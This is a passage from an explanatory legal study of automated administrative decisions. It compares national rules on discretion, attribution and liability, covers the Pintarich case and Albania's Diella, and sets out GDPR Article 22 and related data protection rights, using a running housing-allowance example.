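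Legislators can also combine these approaches. At a conference in Moscow, Taliya Khabrieva, who directs the Institute of Legislation and Comparative Law attached to the Russian government, proposed three rules for automated administration, which the government newspaper Российская газета reported in *Правоведы предложили закрепить три правила применения ИИ властью* (2026). Decisions that require discretion would stay with the official, the body whose competence covers an automated decision would be presumed responsible for it, and citizens could demand that a human consider their case.

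These are a scholar's proposals, not Russian law. Each covers a gap in the others. The discretion rule would not help someone whose bound decision rests on a false fact, but she could use her right to a human. The presumption of responsibility would help people who never think to ask for a human, since the authority could not blame the supplier or the program for an error. Much would depend on details that the newspaper report does not give, such as whether a citizen can make her demand before a decision takes effect.

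One question in the Russian debate is whether a robot may fine a pedestrian for crossing the road in the wrong place. Under Khabrieva's first rule, a camera system could issue the fine if the law sets a fixed sum, but an official would have to choose the penalty if the law gives a range or allows a warning instead.

### Ms Lind's application under each rule

Maria Lind's application is a useful test because it involves both the bound formula and the discretionary hardship clause. The table assumes that the housing office considers both in one decision and that each country's rule applies to that decision.

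| Rule | Granting the allowance to a household below the ceiling | Refusing a household above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Software, if a legal provision permits it | An official, because of the hardship clause |
| South Korea, Article 20 | Software, if a statute provides for it | An official, for the same reason |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Software with rules written by people | Software, but only after an official has assessed hardship |
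| France, 2018 ruling | Software that does not revise its own rules | The same, if the office has defined hardship in advance |
| Canada, directive | Software, if the system is in Level I or II | The same |
| Italy, Article 14 | An official if the system counts as AI; a fixed-rule program may decide | An official |
| Sweden, section 28 | Software | Software |
| Khabrieva's rules | Software, with a human on demand | An official |

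In Germany and South Korea, whether Ms Lind's case can be fully automated depends on the assumption that the allowance and the hardship payment are a single decision. If the legislator had made the hardship payment a separate benefit with its own form, refusing the ordinary allowance would be a purely bound decision. Software could then send Ms Lind her refusal, and no official would consider hardship unless she knew of the other form and applied. The legislator can therefore allow full automation of a case by splitting one benefit into two, without changing anyone's entitlements.

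The refusal is wrong because the register still lists her son, an error that does not involve discretion. Several of the rules might still lead an authority to catch the mistake. A German authority would have to take into account Ms Lind's statement on her form that she lives alone. A Finnish authority would send her file to an official if it had decided in advance that a mismatch between form and register needs individual consideration. Otherwise, she would depend on her request for a correction. In Sweden, the office might breach its duty to investigate by ignoring an obvious contradiction in the file.

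The Canadian rule assigns an impact level to the system as a whole. A refused allowance can be paid retroactively, which points to Level II, while the claimants' poverty and the matching of several registers raise the score. The resulting level is the same for someone who loses a small top-up and for someone who will fall behind with the rent and lose her home.

### How well discretion works as the dividing line

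Discretion is a convenient criterion because lawyers can usually find it in the text of a statute, often from a single word such as "may", and an agency can apply the test before anyone writes any code. However, discretion and the need for a person's judgement do not always go together.

An authority can turn its discretion into rules. Ms Lind's housing office could issue a guideline under which hardship exists when rent takes more than half of a household's income and the household includes a child or a disabled person. Officials often work from such guidelines because they help them treat like cases alike, and software can easily apply this one. The Austrian ministry argues in its notes that discretion does not in itself prevent full automation, especially where an authority can lay down in advance how it will use its discretion. Estonia considered a similar amendment, under which expert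 systems would have chosen between alternatives listed in internal guidelines. Covilla reports that the amendment was shelved for political reasons and that critics thought it neglected cases in which human judgement is essential.

Many legal systems limit how far an authority may go in this direction. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1971, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a ministry could follow its own rule, provided it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Suppose Ms Lind's rent takes 45 per cent of her income and she also pays for her mother's care. She falls outside the guideline but has a good argument for an exception, which a program that tests only the two conditions will not take into account.

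Guidelines therefore make it possible to automate typical cases, but someone still has to recognise the untypical ones. In practice, this tends to fall to applicants, who have to speak up. Austria's draft gives them two opportunities to do so, of which the opt-out is less useful because they must use it before they know that anything has gone wrong.

Vague terms can require judgement even where the law leaves no choice of outcome. Covilla gives the example of a local health authority that inspects fruit sellers and, if it finds rotten fruit, must close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the finding in the newspaper. Choosing among the three measures is discretion. Deciding whether the fruit is rotten is not, but it still requires judgement, because someone has to look at the fruit and decide how bad it must be to count as rotten.

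The words "margin of assessment" in section 35a seem to cover this second question, but German courts rarely recognise such margins. In most fields, they treat a vague term as having one correct application, which they can review in full. Section 35a would therefore not prevent a program from deciding whether two people "live together", as long as a legal provision permitted it. Michigan's fraud findings also depended on a judgement about each claimant's intent. The law did not let the agency choose who had committed fraud, so a rule about discretion would have done little to help the people the agency accused.

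Finland's test handles both difficulties better because it depends on whether a case needs individual consideration, whatever the legal source of that need. Its weakness is that each authority makes the assessment for itself and has a financial interest in the answer. De Bellis describes a stricter criterion in Estonia, where an authority may issue an order automatically only if software can verify all the conditions for making it. Decisions that depend on intent to defraud or on whether fruit is rotten would fail this test. The decision about the household in Ms Lind's case might pass, however, because software can verify a register entry even when the entry is out of date.

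Covilla makes the opposite objection, that the discretion criterion excludes too much from automation. He argues that AI suits discretionary powers that rest on correlations and predictions, such as choosing which areas to inspect for bad fruit or how to distribute transport staff. These examples are weak evidence against section 35a, which does not apply to them because sending an inspector to a street is not a binding decision about a person. His case is stronger for favourable decisions. If a council's software approves a few café tables that nobody objects to, it has exercised discretion without an official, but it is hard to say who has been harmed. Covilla would base the safeguards on how much a decision affects the individual, which is closer to the Canadian approach.

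The designers of a system also exercise discretion when they choose a threshold. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an allowance, 300 of them fraudulently, and software scores each application for fraud risk. With a low threshold, the office stops 1,000 applications for checks and finds 210 of the fraudulent ones, while 790 honest applicants wait for their money. With a high threshold, it stops 300 applications and finds 120 of the fraudulent ones, while 180 honest applicants wait. Statutes rarely settle whether catching 90 more fraudulent applications justifies delaying 610 more honest applicants.

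None of the rules based on discretion covers the choice of the threshold at which software flags a file for review. If officials examine and decide the flagged files, those decisions are not fully automated. If software then approves the rest, each approval may well be a bound decision. Yet the threshold has consequences for 10,000 people, and it may have been set by a programmer or a manager, or left at the supplier's default. Germany's tax code regulates such systems to some extent, through random sampling and regular reviews, but it also forbids tax offices to publish details of their risk software if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. The secrecy is understandable, because tax evaders could exploit the threshold if they knew it, but it means that taxpayers cannot challenge the choice.

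## Who takes the decision in law and who answers for it

Permission to automate a decision does not determine whose decision it is in law. Whether an official or a program refused Ms Lind's allowance, she has to know which body to appeal against, and a court has to know whom it can order to correct any mistake.

### From the statute to the decision

Three steps usually connect a decision to an authority. First, a statute gives a body or an office-holder, in Ms Lind's case the municipality, the power to decide. Second, the municipality lets others use that power, because the council cannot read every application. It might pass the power to the head of the housing office, who authorises caseworkers to sign. Third, the law treats a caseworker's decision within that authorisation as the municipality's own act. If the caseworker retires the next day, the refusal still stands and the municipality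 has to defend it.

A delegate receives a power and exercises it in her own name, whereas an authorised official exercises it in the name of the person who holds it. British ministries rely mainly on authorisation, under the Carltona principle, named after a wartime case. The Commissioners of Works had requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona, a food company. A civil servant had handled the matter, and the company argued that the commissioners had never considered it themselves.

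In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could attend personally to everything Parliament entrusts to ministers. The minister answers to Parliament for the official's decision, and also for leaving important work to someone too junior to do it competently.

Parliament can still require a minister to decide in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The order detaining him was invalid because the Secretary of State had not personally considered his case.

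### Whether software can be a delegate

Software has no legal personality, so it cannot hold a power or be a delegate in the strict sense. It is less clear whether it can stand in for an authorised official under *Carltona*. A minister can control a program at least as closely as they can a large staff, and can answer to Parliament for buying it. But Lord Greene's judgment in that case described responsible officials who consider a matter on the minister's behalf, and a program does not do that in any ordinary sense.

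It is easier to treat software as an instrument. When a housing authority approves a formula and a program applies it, the authority has in effect decided the cases in advance, much as a road authority decides when a traffic light will turn red. This reasoning works for fixed rules and decisions that leave no discretion. It works less well for a machine-learned model, because nobody at the authority has decided how the model will treat a particular case, and it hardly works at all if a language model decides whether a refusal would cause hardship.

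### A letter that nobody read

In an Australian case, a court looked for an official's reasoning behind a computer-generated letter and found none. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and in November 2014 his accountant asked it to waive all the interest. The statute gave this power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

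After speaking to Mr Pintarich, Mr Celantano entered some details into a template. The system generated and sent a letter without his reading it. In the letter, the Deputy Commissioner agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later demanded most of the interest anyway.

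In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, sided with the tax office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt, but held that a decision to waive interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such a situation unlikely to arise often.

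Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the idea that a decision needs a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If Mr Celantano had dictated a letter, got it back with an error and signed it unread, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. Justice Kerr also worried that agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what an officer had been thinking, which the recipient cannot know.

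The majority's approach has some merit, because a faulty template could otherwise cost the public hundreds of thousands of dollars each time someone uses it. But the tax office could have accepted that the letter was a decision and argued that a legal error made it invalid. It chose not to make that argument, which would have required it to identify the error.

Under the majority's test, a fully automated decision would not be a decision at all. People could not rely on automated approvals and might have nothing to challenge if they received automated refusals, though they could argue that an automated demand for money had no legal force. The judgment does not go that far. The majority accepted that its general test might not suit every issue, and the system in the case had only produced a letter.

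In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal because it had too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). The tax office then took the view that waiving interest requires both a mental process and communication of the result, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

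### Statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

Parliaments can remove this doubt with a deeming provision, a rule that something counts in law as something else. Justice Kerr mentioned one in section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decision stands as the agency's. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act similarly treats a program's decisions on benefits as those of the department's secretary. The Migration Act has a similar rule for visas, and lets the minister replace a computer's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly.

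Since the Social Security Act 1998, British law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. This resembles the *Carltona* principle, except that the officer answers for the computer's operation and not for the individual decision.

A deeming provision establishes whose decision it is but not whether the decision is lawful, so it would not have made Robodebt's debts lawful. Deeming is also hard to fit with statutes that require the decision-maker to be satisfied of something. Under one part of the provision in Mr Pintarich's case, the commissioner could waive interest if satisfied that special circumstances made it "fair and reasonable". A program can test conditions that someone has written down, but it is hard to say who is satisfied when nobody has looked at the circumstances.

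The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns Australian drafters about automating judgements such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts. It also tells officials that Senate committees will check whether a bill lets a system take discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether the system might apply preset criteria too rigidly.

Australia still has no general framework for automated decision-making, although the Robodebt inquiry asked the government to consider one in 2023. The government consulted on the idea from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Kate Chaney, an independent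 member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September to create a mandatory framework for government (Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026).

A narrower reform will take effect sooner. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will impose a transparency duty on agencies and companies that automate decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). For now, the statute for each field determines whether a program's output counts as an official's decision.

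### Official accountability in Finland

Finland's constitution was an obstacle to decisions made without an official, because section 118 makes every civil servant responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Anyone who suffers a loss through an unlawful act can ask for the official's punishment and claim damages. The tax administration nonetheless came to issue many decisions without an official, leaving nobody to bear this responsibility. In 2019 a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the practice lacked a sufficient legal basis, and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which reviews bills, pointed to the need for general legislation.

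The legislation that took effect in May 2023 solves the problem by making officials accountable for the procedure. Under the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, an authority must document and test an automated procedure and take a formal decision before putting it into use. It must also specify who is responsible for the procedure. The officials who write the processing rules, approve them and monitor the results answer for that work, though none of them sees Ms Lind's file.

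This fits well with Finland's requirement that people write the rules in advance, because an official who approved a rule can reasonably be expected to know what it does. It would fit a machine-learned model much less well. Even with fixed rules, one mistake can affect thousands of people, and negligence may be hard to prove if one official wrote the rule, another tested it and a third approved it.

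### Who pays

Someone who receives an unlawful refusal usually does best to sue the public body, because it can pay. Ștefan (2026), in *Administrative Responsibility for the use of AI in Public Administration*, traces the French version of this liability to the *Blanco* decision of 1873, in which a French court held that public-law rules govern the state's liability for its services. French law developed the idea of a fault of the service, a defect in how an institution works, regardless of who on its staff caused it. This idea suits cases involving software because the claimant does not have to identify the programmer or official who made the mistake.

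Fault-based liability still requires a fault, which may be hard to show when a system's workings are opaque. Ștefan suggests that courts could find fault in a lack of human oversight, or in a lack of transparency that leaves a decision without proper reasons. Her example is the risk scores that tax authorities use. She also describes no-fault liability, which rests on the idea that some public services inherently carry a risk of harm.

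German courts faced a simple version of this problem long before AI. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice refused compensation after traffic lights malfunctioned and showed green in conflicting directions, because no official was at fault. In 1986 it allowed a similar claim under a North Rhine-Westphalian statute that does not require fault. No-fault liability seems the better model for fully automated decisions, at least where the decision was unlawful, because the authority benefits from automation and the claimant cannot inspect the system.

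The official's own liability is normally narrower. Article 34 of the German constitution shifts liability for an official's breach of duty to the state, which can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. An official who approves a wrong draft after a reasonable check would therefore owe nothing. Separately, her employer can discipline her, for example with a reprimand or dismissal, and a prosecutor can charge her if she committed a crime.

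An authority that has paid compensation may try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on who caused the error and on the contract, which may cap the supplier's liability. If a ministry orders a program that averages income and the supplier builds exactly that, the supplier has a good defence. The authority also needs evidence, so *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) recommends treating traceability, the ability to reconstruct decisions and attribute them to people or systems, as a requirement when buying AI.

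The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It will rarely help people harmed by automated administrative decisions, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for a wrongly refused allowance.

### The official as scapegoat

On 20 November 2026 Russia's justice ministry publicised remarks by Vladimir Kochetkov, who heads its department for registering other agencies' regulations. He reminded a seminar of government lawyers that the law already makes officials answerable for their decisions, including those taken with AI, according to RAPSI's *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения* (2026). He also suggested that each employee could become "a kind of small boss of AI agents".

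Kochetkov was restating existing law to people who draft regulations, so his remarks do not settle what happens when no official takes part. A draft Russian AI law does not settle this either. It would require whoever uses AI for such decisions to notify the citizen and would let the citizen appeal, but Накануне.RU's *Власти обещают дать людям возможность обжаловать решения ИИ* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would be responsible. Experts wanted a responsible person to sign each decision. Khabrieva's presumption would instead make the competent body answerable.

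A signature is a weak basis for holding a caseworker responsible as if she were the system's boss. A manager answers for her staff partly because she can instruct them, check their work and ask for someone better, whereas a caseworker usually cannot choose the system she works with, change its threshold or find out why it gave a particular score. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, because the blame they take protects the system and those who built it.

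There is a convincing case for making the public body responsible for compensation, because the body chose the system, set the caseload and can afford to pay. This is less effective at preventing the next failure, because the money comes from taxpayers and the managers who made the choices may lose nothing. After Robodebt, the state paid compensation, but the corruption inquiry referred no official to prosecutors.

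It makes more sense for the public body to pay in every case and for individuals to answer for what they controlled. Ms Lind's caseworker could then face discipline for ignoring a lease in the file, but not for relying on a score when she could not see how it was produced. Her manager would answer for giving her thirty drafts a morning, and the head of the agency for introducing an untested system. Lord Greene's minister already answers on a similar basis for entrusting work to someone unfit to do it. Managers can still point to a successful test or blame the supplier, so holding them to account depends heavily on the records the authority has kept.

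### Diella, the Albanian "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella was already a chatbot on the government's e-Albania portal. The state's information agency, AKSHI, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

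The government made its legal case through its avatar, Diella, which argued in a video shown to parliament that the constitution refers to institutions at the people's service and not to "chromosomes" (Fortune, 2025). But the constitution also requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, as Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* points out. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) adds that members of the Council of Ministers must be natural persons.

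The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a member. Instead, Article 2 made Prime Minister Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Diella is therefore legally a project for which he answers.

A year later Diella had no ministry of its own and its procurement role was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The question of its status had gone to the Constitutional Court, and nobody had been named as legally responsible for its decisions. This is compatible with the decree, since someone can be responsible for running a system without being the author of each decision. The lack of a named person has mattered little so far because there is no public evidence that Diella decides anything. In November 2026 the Albanian news site 24 Ore's *Ministrja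 Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* still called it a virtual minister and reported on a video of it presenting a new model of centralised procurement.

If Diella did award a contract, the award would have no basis in statute unless a law had given Diella the power to make it. Justice Kerr gave the example of a tax demand from a dog catcher, which is so far outside the dog catcher's powers that it does not count even as a defective decision, and people may safely ignore it. But a court would more probably look for a contracting authority that had used Diella and treat the award as that authority's act.

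A lawsuit over Diella shows whom a claimant holds responsible in practice. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed only to its use as an assistant on the portal. She is claiming €1 million from the Council of Ministers, Rama, AKSHI and the company that helped produce the avatar (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Diella is not a defendant. The administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar immediately but let the case proceed (Ta Nea, 2026, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*).

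In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under restrictions that included house arrest, in an investigation that reportedly concerns irregular tenders. The case is separate from Bisha's. The allegations remain unproven, but they weaken the claim that a system without friends or relatives would make procurement incorruptible, because AKSHI maintains the system.

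## The right to have a person decide under data protection law

The rules on competence and liability determine which body is responsible for Ms Lind's refusal, but they do not let her insist that a person look at her case. In the European Union, data protection law gives her the best basis for demanding this. France's data protection act of 1978 forbade decisions about someone's behaviour that rested solely on an automated profile. That rule was a forerunner of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and also covers Norway.

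Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. These include decisions based on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their income or reliability. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2023 that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody objects, although its wording suggests that people have to invoke the right. An authority therefore breaks the law as soon as it makes such a decision without meeting one of the exceptions.

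### Conditions and exceptions

The word "decision" is broader in data protection law than in administrative law. The Court reads it as covering many kinds of act that affect a person, so an authority would gain little by calling a refusal a message, as the one in Amsterdam did with its Covid support form.

The effect has to be serious. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 list denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. Granting a benefit also has a legal effect, so Norway's housing bank needs an exception for its approvals too. Putting Ms Lind's file in a queue for checks does not change her rights, but if the check delays her money for two months and she falls behind with the rent, that would probably count as a similarly significant effect.

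Article 22 covers machine learning and, unlike the AI Act, fixed-rule programs. It protects only natural persons, so a company cannot use it to challenge an automated permit refusal.

The exceptions allow an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly need the third exception. A housing allowance, for example, is not a contract, and the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that consent is unlikely to be free where a public authority has much more power than the individual. Ms Lind can hardly refuse an automated decision if she needs the money for April's rent. Because authorities need this legal basis, the Norwegian parliament had to pass a specific provision for a system that had been running for years.

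The article lists minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent. In those cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article leaves the safeguards to the legislator. This seems to leave a gap where people cannot choose another provider, but the Court largely closed it in the 2023 judgment by holding that a national law must provide at least the same rights. The law must also require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and protection against discrimination.

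Finland lets people have a decision corrected by a person free of charge, which fits this list well. Sweden's section 28 contains no safeguards, so whether it is compatible with Article 22 depends on the rest of Swedish law, such as the right of appeal.

A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. An automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. If Ms Lind claims hardship because she pays for her sick mother's care, her application contains health data.

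### SCHUFA and scores from another body

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender took the decision.

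In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned that nobody would otherwise have to explain the result, since SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

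The judgment is about contracts, but its reasoning also applies to benefits. Suppose a national ministry sends Ms Lind's housing office a fraud score, and the office refuses nearly everyone who scores badly. The ministry would be taking automated decisions. It would need a law that authorises them and contains safeguards, and it would have to explain the scores to the people concerned. The housing office would still be responsible for the refusals and could not defend them by pointing to the ministry. If the office only used the scores to choose which files to open first and then examined each file afresh, the judgment would probably not apply.

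The Court did not specify how often the outcome has to follow the score, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. If the office refuses 960 of 1,000 applicants with bad scores, its officials may be copying the score, or the score may usually be right. The office could find out by giving officials some of the same files without the scores. If they refuse only 600 of every 1,000, the scores heavily influence the results. British officials who handle requests for advances on Universal Credit never see the score, so they cannot use it to decide, but a long wait for an official could still harm the applicant.

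Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public body two weeks later. The public employment service had developed a system that sorted jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work, which affected the support they received. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but a lower court lifted the ban, partly because advisers could depart from the result and made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far the score determined what advisers did, since their formal power to disagree did not settle the question.

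### What the authority must explain

A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as too low.

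The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The agency could meet this duty by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

In an explanation of this kind, the office could tell Ms Lind that the system had added her son's wages because the population register lists him at her address, and that her income would have been below the ceiling without them. She would then know which entry to correct. A 40-page description of the software would be more complete but much less useful to her.

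The same method works for machine-learned scores, since a developer can change one input and run the model again. But knowing what would have changed the result does not show a person whether the rule behind it is lawful. If Australia's welfare department had told Daniel Reid that he would owe nothing had his employer reported lower annual pay, the statement would have been true but would have distracted him from the averaging. The duty to explain the procedure actually applied is more valuable in a case like his, because that explanation would have revealed the formula.

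The judgment also requires an agency to give the information to the data protection authority or the court if it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case. The Court held that a member state may not settle this balance in advance, as Austria had done with a rule that generally excluded access to trade secrets. An agency that buys its model from a supplier therefore cannot refuse an explanation just because the contract calls the model confidential.

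The right to information under Article 15 clearly covers decisions under Article 22. Article 15 requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves open whether the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. If it does not, applicants affected by such decisions depend on the general duty to give reasons in administrative law.

### Police and criminal justice

Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR when authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. Member states have to turn its rules into national law. Under Article 11, they must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless EU or national law authorises them. Consent or a contract is not enough to permit such a decision. The authorising law must give the person at least a right to human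 intervention. The rights to be heard, to receive an explanation and to challenge the decision appear only in a recital, which is not binding in itself. The directive also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

A benefits office that reclaims an overpayment normally acts under the GDPR, while police who investigate the same claimant for fraud act under the Law Enforcement Directive. The claimant may therefore have weaker guaranteed safeguards in the criminal case, which could send her to prison, than in the benefits case, although criminal procedure gives her other protection.

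The Court has set strict requirements for human involvement in one area of security law, the automated screening of airline passengers' data. Under *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), staff must review each match individually, and states must give them clear and precise rules for doing so. The Court also excluded self-learning systems that change their assessment criteria without human intervention, much as France's Constitutional Council had done for administrative decisions in 2018.

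### When a person's involvement counts

The main criticism of Article 22 is that the word "solely" makes it easy to avoid. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi pointed out in 2017 that even a small amount of human involvement might take a decision outside the article. An office that sends 5,000 automated refusals a month could hire a clerk to spend one minute on each, which would take about 83 hours, roughly half a full-time job. The office would then not need a statute authorising automated decisions, and its applicants would lose their right to human intervention under the GDPR and perhaps their right to an explanation.

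Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful, not a "token gesture". A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a profile without any actual influence on the result, even if a clerk signs it. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A Dutch court took the same approach in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said a team of employees had made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. A lower court had accepted Uber's account. The burden of proof mattered because drivers, like people who claim benefits, cannot see how decisions about them are made. The GDPR requires controllers,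 the bodies that decide why and how to process personal data, to be able to demonstrate that they comply. For a housing office, useful evidence would include the time officials spend on each file, the information they see and the number of proposals they reject.

Authority is easy to put in a job description, so an inspector has to check whether officials use it. This is difficult because an official with plenty of time and full powers may still follow the system out of automation bias, while an official who rarely departs from an accurate system may be doing the job well. Counting rejected proposals could also encourage officials to reject a few sound ones to look independent.

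SCHUFA offers another way to deal with token involvement, because it looks at how much the score influences the outcome. The Court found the automated decision at an earlier stage, in which no person took part, so it did not have to decide how much work a bank employee must do. The drawback is that an accurate score is more likely to count as a decision, because people have reason to rely on it. An authority that wants to use accurate scores may therefore need a statute that allows it, even if its officials work conscientiously. That seems acceptable for public bodies, since a statute would give applicants safeguards whatever the officials' role. The AI Act's separate duties on human oversight apply whether or not Article 22 does.

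### The United Kingdom, Convention 108+ and Brazil

Britain has put the regulators' idea into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Secretary of State can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so a minister could widen or narrow the concept without a new act of Parliament.

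The act also reverses the previous default by generally allowing solely automated decisions, provided that the controller informs the person, lets her comment on and contest the decision, and gives her access to human intervention. Restrictions close to the old ones remain for significant decisions based on sensitive data. A British council no longer needs a data protection exception to refuse someone housing support automatically based on income alone, although it still needs the legal power to make the decision. The stricter rules would apply to a disability benefit because it depends on health data.

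The new rules permit automated decisions by default. Authorities may therefore be less tempted to add a token official, since they gain less by avoiding the rules. But the change also removes Parliament from the process. Under the old rules, an authority that relied on a statute had to find one that required or authorised the automated decision, and the person had a month after written notice to ask for a human decision or a reconsideration. Applicants now have to notice mistakes themselves.

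Convention 108+ is the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Under Article 9, a person may not be subject to a decision that significantly affects her and rests solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A law with suitable safeguards can make an exception. The convention mainly protects the person's chance to be heard, while the GDPR mainly restricts full automation itself. Article 9 also lets a person ask for the reasoning behind data processing whenever its results are applied to her. This right is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it would still apply if an official had a token role. The amending protocol dates from 2018 and can enter into force with 38 ratifications, a number it had not reached by 2025.

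Brazil's General Data Protection Law gives people a weaker right. Under Article 20, they can request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are made solely by automated processing. The law Congress passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review, but a presidential measure removed that requirement before the law took effect. Congress restored it in a modified form in 2019. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, and Congress let the veto stand. Without the requirement, a second run of the software might count as a review, which would not help Ms Lind.

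Brazilian law gives people a right to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision. If the controller invokes trade secrets, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An audit can help against a biased model, but it would not correct a single wrong entry in a person's data.

| Law | When software may decide alone | What the person can demand |
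|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | For a contract, with explicit consent or under a law with safeguards | A human, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the decision |
| Directive 2016/680, Article 11 | Under a law with safeguards | At least a human |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Generally, with restrictions for sensitive data | The same as under the GDPR, plus information about the decision |
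| Convention 108+, Article 9 | After considering her views, or under a law with safeguards | Consideration of her views and the reasoning behind the processing |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Generally | A review, but not necessarily by a human |

### The proposed reform of Article 22

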